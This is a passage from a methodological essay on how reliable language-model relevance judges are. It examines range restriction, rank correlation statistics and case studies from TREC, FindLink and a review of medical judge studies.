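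The embedding cutoffs may still favour runs that use neural networks, just as BM25 cutoffs favour runs that match words. If the neural runs were also the better ones, that bias would raise $\tau$ and make the labels look more reliable than they are. The $\tau$ for the embedding cutoffs fell to 0.702 in 2021, which is a reason for caution.

Even ExecJudges did worse on the best runs. On the 2022 data, its $\tau$ was 0.882 over all runs but 0.244 over the ten that NIST's labels ranked highest. For the top ten in earlier years, $\tau$ was 0.733 in 2019, 0.467 in 2020 and 0.857 in 2021.

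A narrower range of quality should cause some of this. If run scores followed a normal distribution, the best ten of the 59 runs in 2020 would have about 45% of the full spread, and the expected $\tau$ among them would be about 0.79. The same calculation gives 0.72 for 2021. The actual $\tau$ was much lower than expected in 2020 and higher than expected in 2021. With only ten runs, chance may explain part of the difference, and the best runs may also be closer together than a normal distribution implies. The results give little reason to trust ExecJudges's ranking of strong runs, though they don't show that it is less accurate on them.

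### When a wider range of systems makes agreement worse

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, argue that correlations between human and automatic rankings can be misleadingly high because TREC runs vary so widely. This follows from range restriction, provided the judge makes similar errors on all the systems.

Their experiment shows what can happen when that condition fails. They used Google's Gemini models to label passages for two TREC datasets and scored 14 systems with nDCG@10. One was a BM25 search, and seven used language models to reorder its results. The other six were artificial "oracle" rankers that sorted the same results by the human labels, with a few deliberate swaps in five of them.

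For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 2019 data, Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.600 over the six oracles but only 0.077 over all 14 systems, even though the human scores of the full set cover a much wider range. On the 2020 data, the values were 0.867 and 0.143. Balog and colleagues take the difference as evidence of how easily one can manipulate a correlation by choosing which systems to include. The results do support this, although here the more varied set lowered the correlation instead of inflating it.

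Their published scores show where the errors are. For 2019 they divide as follows:

| Pairs of systems | Same order as humans | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Two oracles | 12 | 3 |
| Two language-model rankers | 19 | 2 |
| An oracle and a language-model ranker | 5 | 37 |
| BM25 and any other system | 13 | 0 |

The judge ordered systems of the same type fairly well but put every language-model ranker above every oracle. A study that covered only one type of system would have missed nearly all of the judge's errors.

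Balog and colleagues conclude that language-model judges are strongly biased towards language-model rankers. However, the researchers built the oracles from the same human labels they used to score them, which complicates this conclusion. If two passages are equally useful but an assessor happened to grade one higher, the best oracle puts that one first and gets credit that a real search system could earn only by luck. Some of the reversal may therefore come from the oracles' inflated human scores. To separate this effect from bias in the judge, researchers could build the oracles from one assessor's labels and score them with another's.

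The judge also missed differences between real systems. In 2019, human labels showed a significant difference between two of the language-model rankers, which scored 0.731 and 0.673, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels did not. In both years, Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels showed a significant advantage for a ranker based on Gemini 1.5 Flash over one based on FLAN-UL2, another Google model, while the human labels showed none. If this advantage reflects a bias, it is towards the judge's own model family rather than Google models in general.

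### A correlation of 0.958 across twelve systems

In *FindLink*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a much higher system-level correlation. FindLink is a method for answering questions about cancer research from supplied evidence. A language-model judge and three human reviewers scored answers to 24 questions from 0 to 5. Pearson's $r$ between the judge's and the reviewers' average scores for 12 systems was 0.958. If the 12 systems were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.85 to 0.99.

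The systems' average scores varied widely, from 0.61 to 4.28 in the judge's main evaluation on 120 questions. The three weakest systems also scored very low on similarity to the reference answers, which suggests that many of their outputs were unusable. Under the scoring rules, both the judge and the reviewers give an invalid answer zero, so they almost automatically agree on such answers.

The reviewers rated 19 systems, but the correlation leaves out seven, including four of the five that the judge scored highest in the main evaluation: two reduced versions of FindLink, FindLink's base model with simpler training, and the rival system PaperQA2. The correlation therefore doesn't cover the comparisons that matter most for the paper's claims.

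The judge's averages for the five best systems have about a fifth of the spread of the 12 averages in the correlation. If the judge's errors are the same size throughout, the range restriction formula gives an $r$ of roughly 0.56 among those five. The correlation of 0.958 is therefore good evidence that the judge can tell a failing system from a good one, but much weaker evidence that FindLink is better than its reduced versions.

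### Several statistics on the same labels

Agichtein and colleagues report enough statistics to show how labels fail as well as how often. One of them, $\tau_{AP}$, is a version of Kendall's $\tau$ that gives more weight to errors near the top of a ranking:

$$\tau_{AP} = \frac{2}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1$$

Here $C(i)$ is the number of systems above rank $i$ that really are better than the system at that rank. With ten systems, swapping the best two lowers $\tau_{AP}$ from 1 to 0.78, while swapping the worst two lowers it only to 0.98. Ordinary $\tau$ is 0.96 in both cases.

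The next table compares four sources of labels on the 2020 data. The topic classifier is Gienapp and colleagues' method, retrained on 16 human labels per topic. The last two columns show how often each source gave a 0 to passages that humans graded 3, the highest grade, and how often it gave a 2 or 3 to passages that humans graded 0.

| Source of labels | $\alpha$ | $\tau$ | $\tau_{AP}$ | Mean grade difference | 3 graded as 0 | 0 graded as 2 or 3 |
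|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecJudges | 0.483 | 0.903 | 0.793 | +0.11 | 28.3% | 5.0% |
| ExecJudges with 16 labels | 0.649 | 0.944 | 0.914 | +0.04 | 8.1% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.880 | +0.19 | 17.0% | 4.7% |
| Topic classifier | 0.543 | 0.859 | 0.676 | +0.22 | 6.2% | 9.7% |

The topic classifier looks slightly better than Sonnet on $\alpha$ alone. But its $\tau$ is lower, and its $\tau_{AP}$ shows that the problem is worse among the leading runs. This may be because the classifier gives high grades to about twice as many irrelevant passages as Sonnet does (last column).

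The mean grade difference shows how lenient a judge is, which a ranking may not reveal. Sonnet and the classifier are almost equally lenient on average, but Sonnet ranks the runs much better, so the mean difference alone doesn't show whether leniency will distort a ranking.

Of the three methods other than the labelled version of ExecJudges, ExecJudges without human labels has the smallest mean difference, but its large errors in both directions partly cancel in that mean. It gives the lowest grade to more than a quarter of the best passages. At least 90% of these errors are in four topics, so they have little effect on a ranking based on averages over 54 topics. They would matter a lot to someone using its grades to find the best passages for one of those four topics.

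Merging grades can also change which judge looks better. On Balog and colleagues' 2019 data, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a higher $\kappa$ than Gemini 1.5 Pro on the four-grade scale (0.268 against 0.204). When the researchers merged the grades into relevant and irrelevant, the two were almost equal (0.461 and 0.462). The models therefore differed mainly in which grade they gave, not in which passages they labelled relevant.

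### Why a review can't simply average the results

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used language models to judge medical text, such as clinical notes and answers to health questions. They conclude that judges often agree moderately to strongly with experts, but that reliability varies substantially between tasks. They also note that the choice of statistic depends on the kind of judgement. Studies commonly use $\kappa$ or the intraclass correlation (ICC) for categories and ordered ratings, and Pearson's $r$ or Spearman's $\rho$ for continuous scores.

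These statistics can give very different values for the same scores. Suppose experts rate five clinical notes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale, and a judge gives each note one point more. Pearson's $r$ and Spearman's $\rho$ are both 1. The absolute-agreement ICC is 0.83, because it counts the extra point as an error. The judge never gives the same rating as the experts, so $\kappa$ is −0.19.

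Percentage agreement can be high simply because most answers belong to one class. If 95 of 100 answers are safe, a judge that calls every answer safe agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but its $\kappa$ is zero and it misses all five dangerous answers.

Differences in study design can be just as large. Suppose one study tests a judge on systems of widely varying quality and reports a system-level $r$ of 0.90. Another tests the same judge on systems with a quarter of that spread and reports $\tau$. With errors of the same size, the second study should find a $\tau$ of about 0.30. The average, 0.60, matches neither result, and a table sorted by these values would make the same judge appear much better in one study than in the other.

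Some of the variation that Li and colleagues found between medical tasks may therefore come from the studies' methods. A reviewer can convert $\tau$ to $r$ if the scores are roughly normal, and can adjust for the range of quality if each study reports the standard deviation of its human scores. Neither adjustment turns a within-system correlation into a system-level one, which has to be measured separately.
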